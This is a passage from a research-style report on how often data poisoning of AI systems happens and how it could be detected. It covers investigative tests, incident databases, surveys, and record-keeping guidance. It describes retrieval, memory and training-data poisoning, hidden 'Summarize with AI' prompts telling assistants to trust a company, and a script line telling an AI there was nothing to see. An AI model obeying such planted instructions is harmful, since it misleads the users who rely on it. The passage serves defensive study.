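2. **Switch off retrieval.** An outsider can do this if the product has a setting for web search, and an operator like the clinic can also remove a single document. If the error disappears, it probably came from something the system retrieved. The investigator needs enough attempts here too. Suppose the error appears twice in ten attempts with search on and never in ten with search off. Even if search made no difference, there would be about a 24% chance of both errors falling in the first group.

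3. **Check the instructions and memory.** An outsider can turn off memory or use a new account, and can read the system prompt if the developer publishes it. Only the developer or operator can see who changed the prompt and when. This test should come first if the same subject keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions, as it did with Grok.

4. **Compare model versions.** An outsider can do this where the developer still offers older versions, keeping the prompt and search settings the same. If the error was already present in a model trained before a suspect page existed, that page can't have caused it. The product's name is not a reliable guide to the version. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates after its launch.

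5. **Search the training data.** Usually only the developer can do this properly, though outsiders can search public collections such as Common Crawl. The search should cover correct statements as well as false ones, and different wordings of the same claim. A match only gives the investigator a suspect.

6. **Retrain without the suspect data.** Only someone with the training data and enough computing power can do this. It is practical for a small fine-tuning set, but for pretraining data a developer would probably have to use a smaller model as a stand-in. A second model, trained after removing the same amount of unrelated data, would show whether the change came from the suspect text or just from training again. The developer must remove every copy of the suspect text.

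The clinic's staff could run the first three tests in an afternoon, because they control the search program and can read the system prompt. Someone using a public chatbot could run the first and perhaps parts of the next three. If the error persists with search and memory off, it probably comes from the model or from an instruction the user can't see. Probably only the developer can tell which.

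## Surveys, incident records and expert testimony: why so few cases are documented

Security professionals, incident databases and industry surveys should give a broader picture of how often poisoning happens than a few well-known cases. Some of these sources indicate that it almost never happens, and others that it affected a quarter of organisations in a single year. Much of this gap comes from differences in what people count as poisoning and whether they could recognise it.

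### What practitioners have seen

CSO Online interviewed several security specialists for a May 2026 article on data poisoning and concluded that there were still very few confirmed public examples of large-scale attacks on companies. Rob T. Lee of SANS said that most examples were demonstrations. Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for IBM's X-Force security team, said that academic studies gave more reason for concern than public incident response did. Both are well placed to hear about attacks, but companies call in incident responders when files disappear or accounts behave strangely, and few would do so over a chatbot's wrong answer.

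Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike disagreed, citing the malicious script with a line telling any AI there was nothing to see. The attacker expected an analyst who didn't understand the script to paste it into an AI tool and ask what it did.

This is a real attack, but it was a prompt injection, which doesn't fit the definition of data poisoning that Meyers's own company uses. CrowdStrike's *What is data poisoning?* defines it as an attack in which someone intentionally compromises a training dataset. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public reference work on cyber defence, also limits the term to changes in training data or its labels. The line could affect only someone who pasted that script into an AI tool, whereas poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model. Meyers also didn't say whether the line had worked on any AI tool. CrowdStrike may know of other cases,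 but this one doesn't contradict Lee and Fussell.

There is better evidence that people are tampering with assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prompt, contained in the link, that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This count of attempts doesn't show how often an assistant stored the instruction.

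In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from researchers. He may have been thinking of criminals, while Microsoft was describing something closer to aggressive marketing. The planted instructions Microsoft described were also unusually easy to identify, because anyone who inspects the link can read them.

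### What the incident databases contain

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, the July 2026 release contained 68 case studies. Very few concern poisoned training data. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, an unofficial copy of the catalogue's entry from May 2026, lists two incidents and one research exercise.

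The older incident is from March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, Tay began to write similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. In the other incident, from 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one kind of ransomware. They found that someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single file, which had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some variants didn't run but still counted as that ransomware. PromptRiskDB's summary doesn't name a model that learned from these files or explain what the person wanted. In the exercise, researchers showed that enough expired domains were for sale to poison ten popular datasets.

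ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity, and Cunningham (2026) announced a filter that lets users sort by this label. Roughly, "realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it working on a realistic system, and "feasible" means that it has worked only in research. In the July release, training-data poisoning was "realized", but retrieval poisoning and the poisoning of an AI agent's context were only "demonstrated". By then, Reddit users had got their rabies story into DuckDuckGo's answers, and Microsoft had classed the "Summarize" buttons under context poisoning five months earlier. A "demonstrated" label therefore doesn't show that nobody has carried out the attack. MITRE may have stricter standards of evidence, or its catalogue may lag behind events.

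The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 108 new incidents added in three months. But the database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm, so an entry about poisoning does not confirm that poisoning occurred. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database also relies on public media reports and probably misses many incidents. It would not include the clinic's wrong dose, for example, unless a journalist wrote about it.

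One entry does involve an obvious motive. According to Huntress's *What is AI Poisoning?*, another vendor's guide, scam call centres put their phone numbers into web content about a major cruise line, and AI assistants gave those numbers to customers seeking help. This was most likely retrieval poisoning. The guide also credits Bruce Schneier with the February 2026 test in which one made-up article fooled two companies' AI tools, but that article was Germain's hot-dog page, and Schneier only wrote about it. Someone compiling cases from guides like this could easily count the test twice.

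The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) reports a covert industry that plants false data and backdoors in large models, and classes this as an incident because harm has already occurred. The summary does not identify a model, a victim or a wrong answer, so an investigator would have nothing to check. The monitor's entry on DuckDuckGo attributed an error to poisoned training data, though the error almost certainly came from retrieval. A count of such entries would mostly measure how often news stories use the word "poisoning".

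Vectra AI adds two cases. Between November 2017 and early 2018, attackers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter. In May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that the top trending repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, contained a program that stole passwords. The program was ordinary malware packaged with a model, though Vectra AI calls this "artifact poisoning".

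| Case | Attack or demonstration | What people tampered with | Data poisoning in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Attack | Conversations the chatbot learned from | Yes |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Attack | What the filter learned to treat as spam | Yes, though success is unclear |
| Virus-sharing platform, 2020 | Probably an attack | Samples of ransomware | Possibly; no affected model named |
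| Expired domains, 2024 | Demonstration | Web pages listed in datasets | Yes, but only as an exercise |
| Cruise line phone numbers | Attack | Web pages that assistants find | No, most likely retrieval poisoning |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | Promotion by companies | Assistants' memories | No |
| CrowdStrike's script | Attack | Text pasted into an AI tool | No, prompt injection |
| Chinese "industry chain", 2026 | Alleged attacks | Unspecified training data | Impossible to tell |
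| Hugging Face repository, 2026 | Attack | A program packaged with a model | No, malware |

Of these nine cases, only Tay, Gmail and perhaps the virus-sharing platform involved real attackers tampering with data that a deployed system learned from. None of the three was a modern language model, and the attackers weren't trying to make the system output a plausible false fact.

### What the surveys measured

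Surveys can reach companies that never speak to journalists. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning, and two of them (1.4%) reported poisoning. The team recruited participants through its own contacts and online communities, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share could lie between about 0.2% and 5%. Only 28.7% of participants said they knew anything about attacks on machine learning.

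Grosse and colleagues also found that participants often didn't distinguish failures caused by an attacker from accidental ones. One apparent attack turned out to be a badly configured filter. A larger survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners about their systems and concluded that poisoning and five other attacks that researchers study could all happen in practice. This helps companies decide what to prepare for, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attempts these attacks.

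IO (2025), a company that sells software for managing security and compliance, reports a much higher figure. In its survey of 3,001 security managers in the United Kingdom and the United States, 26% said their organisation had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year, which would be about 780 organisations. With a sample this large, the margin of sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points.

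The greater problem is whether the managers could have known. Recognising poisoned training data takes access and skills that few companies have, and IO's announcement doesn't say how respondents established what had happened or what wording the questionnaire used. Suppose that only 1% of organisations had really been victims and all of them knew it, but that a quarter of the others mistook corrupted or outdated data for an attack. The survey would then report:

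(1% × 100%) + (99% × 25%) ≈ 26%

So the true rate could be 1%, or it could be above 26% if many victims never noticed. According to the same announcement, the share of organisations using AI, machine learning or blockchain for security rose from 27% to 79% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, which suggests that the sample or the questions may have changed.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Roughly one in five reported an attack on AI models or applications. The summary gives no separate figure for poisoning. Because the study covered only breached organisations, the result isn't a rate for companies in general.

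Vectra AI looked for a figure on poisoning in several well-known reports, including the SANS 2026 AI Survey and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and found none. The word "poison" doesn't appear in the World Economic Forum's 64-page *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. Vectra AI's list of sources doesn't include IO's survey. Vectra AI argues that unreliable numbers circulate because nobody has a good one, and IO's 26% is probably one of them.

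### What the government guidance confirms

Some writers cite guidance from the US government and its allies as proof that attacks are common. An earlier CSO Online article states that *AI Data Security*, their joint guidance of May 2025, confirmed that adversaries "are poisoning AI systems across sectors". The guidance does say in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning, which may explain the misunderstanding, but it names no attack, victim or affected sector. It describes what an attacker could do and how little it would cost, citing research from 2023, and calls two methods "viable threats".

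The article also lists four examples it calls prominent. Two are research results, and the third is the Pravda network, whose effect on chatbots is still disputed. The fourth is a summer reading list in two American newspapers that included ten invented book titles. Nobody has suggested that these titles were planted, and they look like ordinary hallucinations.

*AI Data Security* gives a rule for telling an attack from data drift, which is a gradual mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. Drift is the more likely cause of a slow decline in performance, while an abrupt and dramatic change may mean that someone is trying to compromise the model.

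This advice is reasonable for an attack that damages a whole system, but it would often mislead the clinic. A false dose for one drug hardly changes a model's overall accuracy, and an attacker can also add false data gradually. Innocent changes can also be abrupt. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would suddenly spoil a model's predictions.

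### Records that would make a case provable

The guidance is more useful on record-keeping. It recommends a ledger of every change to the data, where people can add entries but not remove them. The curator digitally signs the original data, and whoever makes a later change signs the new version. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

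For datasets that consist of web addresses, the curator should also publish a hash of each item, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who downloads the item later can recalculate the code and discard the item if the codes don't match. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its contents, but it wouldn't protect against a page that was false when the curator first collected it.

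Pages gathered by a web crawler are harder to protect, because nobody has approved an original version to compare them with. The guidance suggests trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control a large number of them. Some propagandists already do, such as the Pravda network, which has 140 subdomains. Counting independent owners would be safer than counting sites, but investigators would first have to identify the owners.

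With such a ledger, the clinic could find out within minutes whose account added the 50 mg figure to its guidelines and what the page contained before. For a commercial model, the guidance recommends that organisations ask the developer for an assurance that the training data contained no known compromised material, but a developer that failed to notice the poison could give that assurance in good faith.

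### Who has to report an incident

A legal duty to report could reveal cases that companies would rather keep quiet. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) notes. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

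The duty to report serious incidents will probably reveal few poisoning cases. The reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish them. The duty depends on how serious the harm is, whatever the cause, so a developer would not have to report a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time. If a patient were seriously harmed, the developer would have to report the incident, but the report could mention poisoning only if someone had found evidence of it.

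Reports are also hard to compare. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* found that organisations had no guidance on how to describe AI security incidents, and it proposes a standard form that records both the attack and the weakness in the AI system. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has based its own reporting standard on this proposal. If companies use the standard, it may at least be possible to distinguish prompt injection from poisoned training data in later surveys.

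### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Attacks on training data may simply be rare. A criminal who wants money usually has easier options. In IBM's study, attacks on AI systems often began with familiar problems such as vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. An attacker needs permission to change a company's internal data in order to poison it, and someone with that permission could steal the data or hold it to ransom instead. This argument is weaker for public web pages, which anyone can write, and it doesn't apply to propagandists, who aren't necessarily after money. An older GZERO Media article, *Warning*, reported that researchers considered concerns about poisoning mostly hypothetical. The people behind Poison Fountain and r/poisonai have since attempted it, but successful attacks on the training of large models may still be mostly hypothetical.

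Attacks could also succeed without anyone noticing. This is plausible because poisoned models in the laboratory experiments kept their normal test scores. Chris Cochran of SANS compares the problem to an upset stomach after a buffet, when the diner has eaten too many things to know which one was bad.

Even when people notice a wrong answer, they usually assume the model made an ordinary mistake. Chatbots are known to make mistakes, so staff correct the answer and carry on. Poisoning can therefore go unrecorded even if the attacker is unskilled and does nothing to hide it. People also mistake ordinary errors for poisoning, as the reading list shows, but those cases at least attract attention.

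Some companies surely know of cases they haven't made public. MITRE (2024) set up a scheme in which trusted members exchange anonymised reports of real AI incidents, which would have little purpose if companies were willing to publish everything. One person invited to take part in Grosse and colleagues' survey declined because of confidentiality. But a company can only conceal an attack it has recognised, so if companies rarely recognise attacks, secrecy can't account for many missing cases.

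How far each explanation applies depends on the type of attack. Retrieval poisoning isn't especially scarce, and several cases are well documented, though people often describe them as hallucinations, spam or pranks. We can't tell from the public record whether attacks on the training data of large language models are very rare or go unrecognised.

### What an absence of confirmed cases can prove

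A systematic investigation could narrow this down. Suppose that investigators examine n wrong answers and confirm poisoning in none of them. Let p be the share of wrong answers that poisoning causes, and d the probability that an investigation recognises poisoning when it is there. Each investigation then has a probability of p × d of producing a confirmed case, and the chance that all n produce none is:

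(1 − pd)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For a large n, that happens when n × p × d is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The limit is therefore:

p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If investigators check 1,000 errors and would recognise one poisoned case in ten, poisoning could still cause up to 3% of errors.

| Errors investigated | Every case recognised (d = 1) | One in ten recognised (d = 0.1) | One in 100 recognised (d = 0.01) |
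|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% | No limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The value of d depends heavily on the poisoning route. An operator who can read the retrieval log and remove a document might recognise most planted documents, so a thousand clean results would be good evidence that retrieval poisoning is uncommon there. Someone without access to the training data might recognise one poisoned model in 100 at best, and the same thousand results would be consistent with poisoned training data causing up to 30% of the errors. Hardly anyone believes the share is that high, but the investigations would not rule it out.

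Developers could measure d by planting falsehoods in a test system, mixing the resulting errors with ordinary ones, and giving them all to investigators. If the investigators recognised 5 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of d would be 0.1. Because this sample is small, the true value could be as low as about 0.04, which would raise the limit for 1,000 investigations from 3% to about 7.5%.

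The formula also assumes that the errors are a random sample and independent of one another. Users tend to report absurd answers and overlook plausible ones, so reported errors are not a random sample. They may not be independent either, because a single planted article could cause hundreds of wrong answers. If 1,000 errors concern only 50 different claims, n is closer to 50, and the limit rises to 60%.

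None of the existing databases can show how many wrong answers have been checked for poisoning. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but inclusion doesn't mean that anyone looked for poisoning. An investigator who checks an odd answer and finds an ordinary cause has little reason to publish the result, although estimating how often poisoning is the cause requires those results as much as confirmed attacks.

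### Too few known cases to learn from

The shortage of confirmed cases also makes new cases harder to confirm. Someone investigating a suspicious answer from a language model has almost no real attacks on training data to compare it with, and has to rely on poisoned data that researchers created for experiments.

A handful of cases would be too few to test a detector. If a detector caught all of three known attacks, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, because a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of catching three in a row. If it caught all of 30 known attacks, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about 90%.

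The documented cases are also likely to be the easiest to recognise. Tay's abusive tweets were visible to everyone on Twitter within hours, and the Reddit users who invented the rabies story had named their forum after what they were doing. A detector trained on such examples might work well on pranks but miss an attacker who secretly changed a single drug dose.
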